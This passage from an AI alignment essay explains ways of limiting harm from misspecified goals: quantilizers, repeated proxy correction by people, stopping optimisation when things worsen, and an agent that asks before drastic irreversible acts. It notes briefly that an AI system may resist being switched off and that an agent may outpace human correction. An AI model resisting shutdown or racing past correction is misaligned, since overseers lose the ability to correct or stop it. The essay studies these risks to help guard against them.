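A goal that is right on average can be enough for a system that optimises less hard. Cross and colleagues suggest quantilizers, which choose at random from the top fraction q of options instead of taking the single best one. Suppose G differs from U by m on average under some base distribution of options. A quantilizer chooses any given option with at most 1/q times its base probability, so its average error is at most m/q. The same steps as in the 2ε derivation show that it loses at most 2m/q compared with choosing from the truly best fraction q.

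For example, an agent might control a junction whose 20 switches have about a million possible settings, and be wrong about only one of them, a crash that it rates as perfect. A maximiser would choose the crash, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose it with a probability of about one in 10,000.

But choosing this way is useful only if the base distribution already contains plenty of good options, as the things people normally do might. If good states are much rarer than q, most of the top fraction is bad even by the right goal. For example, choosing from the best 1 percent of random arrangements of atoms would not produce a city. The risk also adds up over repeated choices. An agent that makes 10,000 such choices about the junction has a 63 percent chance of causing at least one crash.

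Another reply is that people can correct the goal as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can work in their model. People give the agent a proxy made of the attributes they currently care about most, relative to the resources each requires, and replace it as the world changes. Each proxy then improves true utility near the state where people chose it. The guarantee holds only if the agent doesn't waste resources or change the world too quickly for people to react. This formalises Grace's race between correction and influence.

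Neth replies that people use proxies because they can't measure every attribute, so they may not know which ones to put in the next proxy. Neth's less ambitious suggestion is to stop optimising when things start getting worse. People then need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling. But harm can be delayed or have causes other than the optimisation, and an AI system may resist being switched off.

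Steve Byrnes, commenting on Grace's post, suggested a way to reduce that last risk. An agent that understood and respected people's wish to stay in control would ask before doing anything drastic and irreversible, so people could still correct its other mistakes. Its goal could then be wrong in many respects, as long as it was right about when to ask. The agent would also have to recognise which actions are drastic, and an edit to a single letter of a genome might not look like one.
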